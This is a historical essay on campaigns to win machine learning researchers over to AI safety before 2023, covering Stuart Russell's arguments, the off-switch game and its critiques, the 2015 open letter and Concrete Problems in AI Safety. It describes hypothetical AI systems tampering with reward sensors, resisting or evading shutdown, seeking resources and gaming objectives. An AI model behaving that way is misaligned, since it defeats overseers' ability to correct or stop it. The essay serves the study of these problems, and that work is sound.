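# Efforts to win machine learning researchers over to AI safety before 2023

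## Machine learning in the early 2010s and why its researchers mattered

Between about 2013 and 2022, a small number of academics, funders and research groups tried to persuade mainstream machine learning researchers that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous and that work on its safety deserved some of their time. Nobody directed the effort as a whole. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued the case in public. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, paid for research. Smaller groups wrote research agendas, ran workshops and talked to researchers one at a time. The researchers they hoped to persuade formed a fairly small profession. They published at conferences such as NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018) and ICML, and worked in university departments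 or technology company laboratories.

Machine learning means building systems that learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. Deep learning, the dominant approach since about 2012, is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that could do roughly all human intellectual work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users actually want.

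*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky's 2016 account of Open Philanthropy's plans, illustrated the difficulty of alignment with a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games by maximising its score. A far more capable learner of the same kind, acting outside the game, could get even more reward by tampering with the sensor that registers it and by preventing anyone from switching the system off. This behaviour would formally solve the problem the programmers set, and it might never appear in testing, because the system would need considerable skill and access to the world before it could try.

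An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. "AI safety" in the broad sense covers research meant to reduce any harm from AI systems, including the unreliability and opacity of current ones, and in the narrow sense only research meant to prevent catastrophe from very capable AI. Someone who makes image classifiers harder to fool works on AI safety in the broad sense and may have no opinion about extinction.

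### Deep learning's sudden success

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reported an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. An error meant that the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. The network had eight layers and 60 million adjustable parameters, and it learned from 1.2 million labelled images in under a week on two graphics cards. The researchers expected faster hardware and larger datasets alone to improve the results.

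Few people in the field had expected this. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recalled that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Conitzer, an AI researcher then at Duke University, wrote in his 2016 essay *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI researchers had dismissed this line of work until the few who stuck with it began to get results.

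If the experts had misjudged their own field over just a few years, their confidence that AGI was remote deserved less weight than it seemed to. But Conitzer also concluded that nobody, including the people warning about AI, could forecast its progress to the end of the century.

Anyone who wanted to change what these researchers worked on also had to consider how they built their careers. Conference papers count for most in computing, whereas journal articles do in most sciences. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) notes that competitive conferences may accept fewer than one submission in five. The Computing Research Association's 1999 memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, already described conference publication as the field's preference.

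After a workshop at NeurIPS 2019, Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* that accepted papers decide whether professors get tenure, when students graduate and what jobs they find. They complained that reviewers wanted every paper to be novel and to beat all earlier systems on some standard test. Reviewing was also erratic, and an experiment at the 2014 conference suggested that most of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of reviewing. Doctoral students who spent a year on a subject that reviewers thought unscientific were therefore risking their career prospects, whatever they believed about the dangers of AI.

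### Warnings from outside, and the AAAI panel

The people who worried about advanced AI before 2013 mostly stood outside this system. Much of the concern came from two small organisations, the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. The Singularity Institute was a Californian non-profit that later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in about 2005 with money from the technology millionaire James Martin. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a mid-2010s survey by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the budget of each at about $1 million a year. Even in 2016, Karnofsky found little overlap between the staff of such groups and people with substantial experience of mainstream AI research.

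The field's leaders had already considered the matter once. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society for AI researchers, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. The AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Tom Dietterich, but not Geoffrey Hinton, of the AlexNet team, or LeCun. The members talked by email and telephone for some months, met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, and took their findings to the field's big international conference, IJCAI (2009), that July.

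One of the panel's three subgroups examined long-term fears, including the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The subgroup recommended outreach to the public to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were and to turn attention to nearer problems. The campaign of the following decade instead tried to persuade researchers to take long-term risks seriously.

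The panellists agreed, however, that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and assess how likely one was. The other two subgroups covered privacy, systems that can explain their reasoning, malicious software that learns, and legal liability for the decisions of autonomous machines.

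The interim report is good evidence of senior opinion in 2009. It is much weaker as an argument, because Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, proposed sharing the reasons for scientists' comfort but did not give them. They had chosen Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. But the biologists met after a moratorium on their own experiments, whereas AI researchers, by the chairs' account, openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. No final report had appeared by then. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the long-running project of that name back to the panel.

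In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled the panel studying the issues carefully but without urgency, while the warnings came from outsiders who seemed alarmist. Since then, Selman reported, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds about the pace of progress, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. Older planning and reasoning techniques were built on the assumption that other systems would supply perception, and such systems were now emerging. Selman gave no count, so this is one well-placed person's impression. More researchers thought human-level AI was approaching, but there was no consensus on what to do about it.

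### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, in the middle of this change. He argued that a machine able to improve itself could soon leave human intelligence far behind, and that humanity might cause its own extinction if it did not manage the process very carefully. The book became a bestseller. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) recorded endorsements from Elon Musk and Bill Gates and a similar warning from Stephen Hawking. Khatchadourian observed that the people who saw no problem tended to work in AI. Many prominent researchers found Bostrom's views implausible, or a distraction from the benefits and harms the technology would soon bring. Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel and now ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and Jaron Lanier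 of Microsoft thought the dispute was really about religion.

Bostrom spoke at an AI conference in Phoenix in 2016. Conitzer, who attended, could not remember a recent speaker who had been as controversial. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. Others urged an open mind but did not go as far as agreeing with him. Conitzer assumed that most shrugged and went back to work. On a panel after the talk, Etzioni drew laughs by pointing out that it had contained no data, then conceded that the problem did not allow for any. Dietterich, by then president of AAAI, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiment could test the idea.

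So the charge that this was philosophy and not science had some merit. But it does not settle much, because the lack of an experiment leaves both the danger and the reassurance unproven.

Conitzer, who held a Future of Life Institute grant and was not hostile to AI safety, attributed machine learning researchers' coolness toward it to their field's history. Early AI researchers had promised too much, their methods had failed outside toy problems, and funding had collapsed more than once, in what people called an "AI winter". Those who stayed in the field learned to avoid anything that sounded like hype, and many in machine learning stopped calling their work AI at all. Their peers respected them for better algorithms for established problems, not for philosophical arguments. They had also watched computers beat chess champions with special-purpose techniques that didn't work on other problems,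 so they tended to take a new success as a sign that the hard problems lay elsewhere.

While some dismissed Bostrom's book, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis answered it at length within months. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he disputed in particular the claim that making a machine behave ethically would be especially difficult. But careful replies had to compete with a lot of careless commentary. Brundage wrote in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a sympathetic review, that Bostrom's ideas were widely misdescribed, and Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that people kept bringing up science fiction.

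The AAAI panel had discussed the intelligence explosion five years before the book, but the book started the wider conversation. It made the subject so public that researchers who had never thought about it were asked for an opinion. Many resented this, and Conitzer mentioned their frustration at seeing every other news article about AI illustrated with the Terminator.

### Why the campaigners wanted researchers on their side

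The most obvious reason machine learning researchers mattered was that AI safety needed people to do its technical work. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that academic machine learning already contained people with the right skills for alignment research. Dewey found no comparable field for strategy and policy. Alignment still lacked professors willing to host students, students who wanted to work on the problems, and workshops where they could meet, and each of these depended on the others. Grants could supply all three. This kind of work is called field-building, the deliberate effort to draw people, money and prestige into a research area.

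Dewey thought growing the field was sensible even if AGI arrived early, because doctoral students already had most of the necessary training and could begin at once. If alignment proved easy, the world would have lost little. Dewey admitted that growing a field might not be the right strategy, but a funder could at least measure the growth, unlike the long-run future of civilisation.

Researchers also had leverage over their employers. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that "researchers individually have a lot of power", since they were in short supply. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In 2018, some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and the company then announced that it would not renew the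 contract. Governments listened to AI experts too. A group of 52 experts from universities, industry and civil society wrote the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI.

These cases only partly support the campaigners' reasoning. The successes concerned weapons, contracts and ethics principles, and Belfield attributed them to scarce talent and a coherent shared culture. The researchers disagreed about the dangers of AGI, so they could hardly press a common demand on that issue.

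In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) argued that rules imposed from outside, such as by governments, work well or badly depending on how the people under them react, and can even backfire. Baum wanted more effort put into motivating AI researchers to build beneficial systems, through the norms of their own community and messengers they already respected.

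Karnofsky also feared that lurid press coverage might lead to premature regulation, and that researchers who opposed regulation might then turn against any talk of risk. He worried that funding work leading researchers had not endorsed could make the whole subject look unserious. He saw little in the culture or institutions of machine learning that rewarded people for working on AI risk. He regarded the cause as a bet, based on a chance of at least 10 per cent that AI would transform the world within 20 years on the scale of the industrial revolution.

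### Belief, respectability and work

Winning researchers over could mean convincing them that advanced AI is dangerous, getting them to accept the danger as a respectable topic for a colleague or student to pursue, or changing what they themselves work on. Any one of these could happen without the others. The AAAI panellists of 2009 mostly rejected the danger but still favoured research on verifying how systems behave. Conitzer used a safety grant to study how present-day AI might make ethical decisions, though he held that nobody yet knew how to address superintelligence usefully. A researcher could also believe in the danger and continue to work on improving speech recognition.

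Each aim also needs its own kind of evidence. Surveys and interviews help show what researchers believed. Workshops and accepted papers at the main conferences help show whether the field saw safety research as respectable. Publication counts and students' careers come closest to showing whether researchers changed what they worked on, though a count that defines safety broadly will include many people who never considered catastrophic risks.

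In 2016, Open Philanthropy staff asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers for a conversation, deliberately seeking out sceptics, and 25 agreed. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than expected, and general support for Open Philanthropy's goals among those who had a view. But most had spent little time thinking about AI safety, and a few eminent researchers who the staff suspected were highly sceptical had declined to talk.

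## Stuart Russell's public case and the 2015 open letter

AI researchers could dismiss most early warnings about advanced AI as the work of outsiders, but it was harder to dismiss Stuart Russell. Many of them had learned the subject from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. Over 1,300 colleges and universities used it, according to Martin Ford's interview *Stuart J. Russell*. The book presents AI as the design of rational agents, systems that choose actions to best achieve the objective their designers have given them. Russell came to believe that this definition, which he had done much to make standard, was the source of the danger.

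Russell's interest predated deep learning's success. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture", according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), and got the impression that most of the field did not want to think about the long-term effects of major advances. The 2009 third edition of the textbook explained the intelligence explosion and cited Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, but this took up only a few pages of a very long book. Russell did not begin to press the point in public until 2013.

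### From a conference panel to the Reith Lectures

On 9 August 2013 Russell chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" at IJCAI in Beijing. The AAAI panel had presented its findings at IJCAI four years earlier. The speakers in Beijing were Henry Kautz, a former AAAI president, Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute and Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, Russell started from researchers' own ambition to build intelligent systems, the more intelligent the better, and their belief that they can. He wrote that success would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last event in human history".

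In *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, a blog post from the same month, Bryson (2013) described a full hall on a Friday afternoon and a discussion that was "intense but cordial". The panellists argued over whether humanity ever faces existential threats. One optimist held that catastrophes wipe out particular groups but never everyone, and Bryson answered that groups are getting bigger. Someone in the audience asked what the speakers recommended. As Bryson remembered it, Russell wanted AI researchers to organise, as scientists had over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists had.

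Six months later Russell told GiveWell why he thought so few of his colleagues worked on the problem. Some didn't take it seriously because its main proponents had been science fiction writers and people without strong technical credentials. Others saw it as a technophobic attack on their field. Most were busy with more immediate problems. He thought the main obstacle was that nobody had a technical framework for studying the risk rigorously. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat of a week or two to develop one, and he expected publication and the first useful results to take a few more years. He thought government science funders were unlikely to fund the work before then.

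Russell next addressed a far larger audience. In April 2014 he published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, tied to the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent computer. *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), the version that the Independent ran on 1 May, repeated the line from Beijing about the biggest event in history and perhaps the last. The four wrote that if aliens said they would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, yet this was roughly how it was treating AI. The article came out before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so Russell was not just reacting to the book. But the Independent's headline named only Hawking, and readers could easily miss that an AI researcher had co-written the piece.

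That autumn, in *The Myth Of AI*, an essay on the website Edge, Lanier (2014) set out at length his comparison of such fears with religion. He wrote that if cheap assassin drones ever appeared, it would hardly matter whether terrorists or an algorithm directed them, and that society would do better to control the drones. Russell was one of 18 people who commented. His reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it gives no reason to think AGI is near, and Russell did not claim that it did.

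The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that Russell advised, reported in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) that he asked only for "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". He rejected regulation of basic research, which was reassuring to anyone who feared government interference. He wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values, much as fusion researchers treat containment as part of their job. That was asking a great deal, because it meant telling colleagues that they had been working toward the wrong target.

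Russell continued to make the case in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a New York Times essay that autumn, excerpted in The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), he dismissed the Hollywood plot of a robot that becomes conscious and hates people. In 2020 he and Norvig published a fourth edition of their textbook, in which they no longer assumed that an AI system has a fixed objective it knows completely. This may have been his most lasting intervention, since the textbook reached students before they had chosen a specialism. In 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, a prestigious annual radio series, and called the first "The Biggest Event in Human History".

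### The argument

Russell defines intelligence as the quality of a system's decisions, meaning how well its actions can be expected to achieve its objective. His argument does not depend on machines having feelings or consciousness. AI researchers had worked for decades to improve decision quality, whatever the objective. Russell's argument, as set out on Edge and in later work, adds three claims.

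Russell's first claim is that people will give machines the wrong objective, because nobody knows how to write out human values in full. He usually compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

An instrumental incentive is a reason to seek something because it helps with almost any goal. A machine with a fixed objective has such an incentive to stay switched on and to acquire resources, even if nobody programs it to want to survive. Russell's version of this point is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

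The remaining claim is that a system optimising a quantity that depends on only a few of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values, because it could use any resources left there for its objective. If people care about one of the variables the designers left out, the result may be very bad for them.

For example, a machine might split 10 units of effort between speed, *s*, and care, *c*. Its owner values both, with diminishing returns, so the true value of a split is √*s* + √*c*. The best split is 5 and 5, worth 4.47. But the designers score the machine on √*s* alone, so it picks *s* = 10 and *c* = 0, which is worth 3.16 to the owner. The score doesn't penalize care, but moving the last unit of effort from care to speed raises the score by 0.16. The owner loses 0.84 from that move, which the score doesn't count.

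The same faulty objective does more harm as the machine gets better at pursuing it, which is another reason early tests can mislead. If the machine could shift only one unit away from the even split, the owner would get 4.45 instead of 4.47 and would probably never notice.

The example also shows the argument's limits. The owner loses less than a third of the value, which is not a catastrophe. The outcome is disastrous only if losing the neglected variable is ruinous. If the value of care were log *c* instead of √*c*, for instance, the total would fall without limit as care approached zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied the general case for a world with limited resources and gave necessary and sufficient conditions under which endlessly optimising an incomplete objective drives true value arbitrarily low. They also found that letting the owner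 revise the objective along the way can improve the outcome. Russell's "often" is therefore right, as long as it is not read as "always".

Critics have also asked whether every objective pushes variables to extremes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, notes that the claim is not immediately obvious. It is likely to hold for a machine that maximises something, but a machine that only has to keep its variables at plausible values might behave differently. The post concludes, however, that trying to hold a quantity steady can also be dangerous.

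### Uncertainty and the off switch

Russell proposed building machines that do not know exactly what people want. *AI and uncertainty*, a magazine account, traces the idea to a sabbatical in Paris. He was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on his way to a choir rehearsal when he decided that the purpose of AI was the overall quality of human experience. In *Human Compatible* he turned this into three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do.

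Russell and his co-authors, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, put the idea into mathematical form in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They wanted to test a dispute that had until then been argued informally, over whether a machine would resist being switched off if nobody had programmed it to protect itself.

In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise value for the human, but it has only a probability estimate of what the action is worth to her.

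If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot instead defers to a human who judges correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone, and it equals the expected harm that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

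The incentive can shrink if the human makes mistakes or if the robot becomes nearly certain, and the paper covers both cases. In this table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −10 while the robot's confidence that the action is good varies.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a faultless human | Defer to a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
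| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

In the last row the robot does better to ignore the fallible human. With these payoffs the rule is simple: deferring beats acting only while the robot's own chance of being wrong is higher than the human's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people err mainly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off. For a robot whose estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is

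Δ = σ² × *R* − |μ| × *C*

where *R* measures how closely the human's decisions track the action's real value and *C* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty (a larger σ²) favours deference, and a stronger opinion (a larger |μ|) works against it.

Russell and his co-authors replied that a machine should not always defer. Their example was a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. They argued that designers must represent the machine's uncertainty accurately. An overconfident machine will be hard to correct, and an underconfident one will be useless because it will keep stopping to ask. They added that even a machine that knew someone's preferences perfectly would still have a reason to listen to her if she knew a crucial fact that it did not.

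But accurate uncertainty is a lot to demand. Carey (2017) pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an off switch is meant for cases where everything else has failed, including the programmers' account of what the machine should be uncertain about. In Carey's example, the programmers have a one-in-ten chance of getting a sign wrong in the machine's reward function. Half of the faulty machines ignore an instruction to shut down and cause a loss of 50, which outweighs all the good that the working ones can do. A machine hard-wired to obey does better, with an average gain of 0.9, as long as it cannot find a way around the switch. The theorem is sound, but its guarantee doesn't hold when the programmers have made this kind of mistake, which is when people would need it most.

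*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, later exposed another gap by dropping the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In one example, an assistant can tell whether a piece of code for deleting files suits the old or the new version of an operating system, but only the user knows which version is installed. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks before running the code. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old-style code without asking, since a mistake there does little damage, and asks only about the new-style code, which could crash the computer. So even with a perfectly rational user, the best policy sometimes involves acting without asking her. Giving her more information does not reliably fix this, and in some cases makes the assistant defer less.

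The off-switch game mattered to the campaign more as a start on the framework that Russell had told GiveWell was missing than as a finished solution. Other people could now find faults in it and publish them, as in ordinary research. But two of the earliest papers to do so came from people already close to the safety groups. MIRI supported Carey's work, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx series. The papers show that the problem had become technical, but they are weak evidence that it had won over anyone new.

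### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped found the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". It brought together AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers and people who had been warning about superintelligence. The organisers kept journalists out so everyone could speak freely. An open letter followed within days. Russell drafted it and signed first, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert*, a reprint from Quanta Magazine.

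CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. They included Dietterich, then president of AAAI, Horvitz of Microsoft, Norvig, and all three founders of DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also lists as signatories LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known figures in deep learning, and Ilya Sutskever of the AlexNet team. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk signed too, and Musk paid for the research grants that followed. The letter eventually had more than 11,000 signatories.

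The letter they signed was very mild. It begins with the field's successes and the huge potential benefits of AI, including the eradication of disease and poverty. The closest it comes to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The signatories recommend research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and say that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The words "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear. Nine months earlier Russell, Hawking and Tegmark had written that AI might be the last event in human history, but all three signed this letter, which almost any engineer could accept.

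The letter's wording fitted the obstacles Russell had described to GiveWell. Praise for AI's benefits would reassure colleagues who felt under attack, and research directions "that can be pursued today" would appeal to those with no time for speculation.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which accompanied the letter, gave the details. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted it with input from the conference's participants. They put the short-term topics first: unemployment, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. Under computer science they listed four areas: verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means making sure that the specification is right. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as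 possible could meet its specification by dumping the dirt and collecting it again. Security means protecting the system against attackers, and they summed up control in the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

The long-term part used the same four headings for systems that might surpass people at most mental work. Under "control", Russell and colleagues described such systems' incentives to avoid shutdown and gather resources, and called for research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction. Readers who had agreed with the first list would find the second a natural continuation. The part ended with superintelligence and the intelligence explosion, where they quoted the AAAI panel's doubts along with its call for more research.

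"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justified the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. A modest premium makes sense if the chance of a fire is more than negligible, and few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of human-level AI was negligible. The comparison works for probability, but an insurer has to pay after a fire, whereas early research helps only if people can make progress before they know what the machines will look like. Conitzer took the long-term concern seriously but doubted that they could.

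The 2015 priorities covered a wide range of work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a later agenda focused on the risk of human extinction, placed many of its research directions under them, and a specialist in driverless car liability could have done the same.

### What the signatures show

The letter was so broad that a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory believed. Signing it meant supporting AI safety in a general sense, which someone who thought AGI was centuries away could do without contradiction. LeCun signed, as did Etzioni, a year before Etzioni drew laughs at Bostrom's expense in Phoenix. In September 2015, LeCun gave an interview that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cited for the view that a machine will not resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to protect itself. This view contradicts a central step in Russell's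 argument, and LeCun still rejected that step when he and Russell debated in 2019.

The number of signatures is even harder to interpret than the names. Anyone could sign, so most of the thousands who did may not have been AI researchers, and nobody recorded how many people read the letter and declined. Survey researchers later showed conference authors Russell's argument and asked whether they agreed with it, a question that was not part of the letter.

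The letter is better evidence that safety research had become more respectable than that the field's leaders had changed their minds about the danger. The heads of the main AI societies and laboratories signed it alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky, supporting research that included the control of very capable machines. Six years earlier, an AAAI subgroup had wanted to calm the public. Now a doctoral student who wanted to study corrigibility could point to a letter the field's leaders had signed.

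The open letter did not end the hostility. Russell and colleagues noted that some people had called their research agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously" contested. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) reproduces the abstract for his public lecture that spring. In it, Russell acknowledged that some of the mainstream AI community dismissed the concerns, and he called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field".

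Russell's reputation counted against him among deep learning researchers. David Krueger, then a graduate student in Montréal and later an AI safety researcher, recalls that people around him dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher, short for "good old-fashioned AI", the hand-programmed reasoning systems that came before machine learning. Krueger had been excited to see someone of Russell's standing speak out, and had hoped it would settle whether serious people were worried. This is one person's memory, written more than a decade later by someone who shared Russell's concern. But Krueger was at one of the leading deep learning centres, and his account fits where Russell had been making his case. IJCAI, AAAI and *AI Magazine*, which published the priorities document, covered AI as a whole, while deep learning researchers mostly followed NIPS and ICML.

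The label was an unfair description of his work. In 2000 Russell and Andrew Ng published an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants by watching what they do. This is a form of machine learning, and his proposal for safe AI grew out of it. But he did keep some distance from the deep learning camp. In a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, he remarked that the neural network community felt it was in the ascendancy, and said that an intelligent system also needs knowledge and reasoning. Colleagues who thought that larger networks and more data would be enough had some reason to place him in a different camp. The off-switch game would not have changed their minds, because it contained no neural network and offered no experiment they could run on one.

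## Research agendas written for machine learning researchers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) described five kinds of accident that a machine learning system might cause. For each, it suggested several approaches and first experiments that deep learning researchers could run, which the off-switch game had not given them. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Their co-authors were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI, a laboratory then less than a year old. The group was hard to dismiss as old-fashioned AI researchers. Amodei, for example, had earlier helped lead a speech recognition project at the Chinese company Baidu.

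### A paper built to win agreement

Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recorded Amodei's account of his motives. He pointed to speech recognisers that did almost as well as people on clean recordings of American speakers but terribly on accented or noisy speech, and to Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them "quite thought provoking", but he thought that researchers should, for now, stick to the kinds of system that existed. He thought useful technical work was scattered across largely unrelated literatures, and he wanted to fill the "middle space" between that work and visionary writing about the far future.

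This kind of agenda had an audience among researchers. Conn had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer, where researchers insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues and then described their own work on control, transparency and bias.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers superintelligence in a few sentences. Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom's book as an example of the extreme scenarios that dominated public discussion, and wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They added that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation, as Davis and other critics had said. They placed the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community". They did not call the larger fear mistaken, but wrote that the risk of bigger accidents was harder to gauge and that they wanted an approach to safety that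 would stay relevant as systems became more powerful.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had closer links to the campaign than its first page suggested. The acknowledgements thank Norvig, Sutskever and Google's Jeff Dean, as well as Karnofsky, Dewey and MIRI's Jessica Taylor. A Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano's work. Amodei also served as a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, according to a speaker's biography from his time at OpenAI, published by Microsoft for *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*.

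Amodei and Olah later helped found the AI company Anthropic. In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, transcribed by Coconote, one of them called the paper "almost a kind of political project", undertaken when many people did not take safety seriously. The plan was to collect problems that people already agreed were reasonable and to find credible authors at several institutions. The speaker had talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. Another co-founder, who joined OpenAI in 2016, recalled that it seemed like "the first mainstream AI safety paper". The co-founders have an interest in how the paper is remembered, but its choice of authors and long acknowledgements support their account.

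### Five problems and a cleaning robot

The paper's running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. The designers write an objective function, a formula that scores the results, and hope that it captures what they want.

A negative side effect occurs when the reward formula leaves something out. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designers could subtract points for broken vases, but an office also has sockets, walls and furniture, and nobody can list everything a robot might ruin. This is Russell's argument about neglected variables on a smaller scale. Amodei and colleagues proposed a test in a simple simulated world, where an agent has to move a block past many vases.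 The layout changes every time, and the agent gets no explicit instruction to avoid the vases.

Their main suggestion was an impact penalty, which subtracts points for changing the surroundings. Suppose a fast route earns the robot 10 and causes damage scored at 4, while a slow route earns 8 and causes none. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the robot maximises

score = reward − λ × damage

The fast route then scores 10 − 4λ and the slow route scores 8. Without a penalty, the robot takes the fast route. It takes the slow route when λ exceeds 0.5, because 10 − 4λ is then less than 8.

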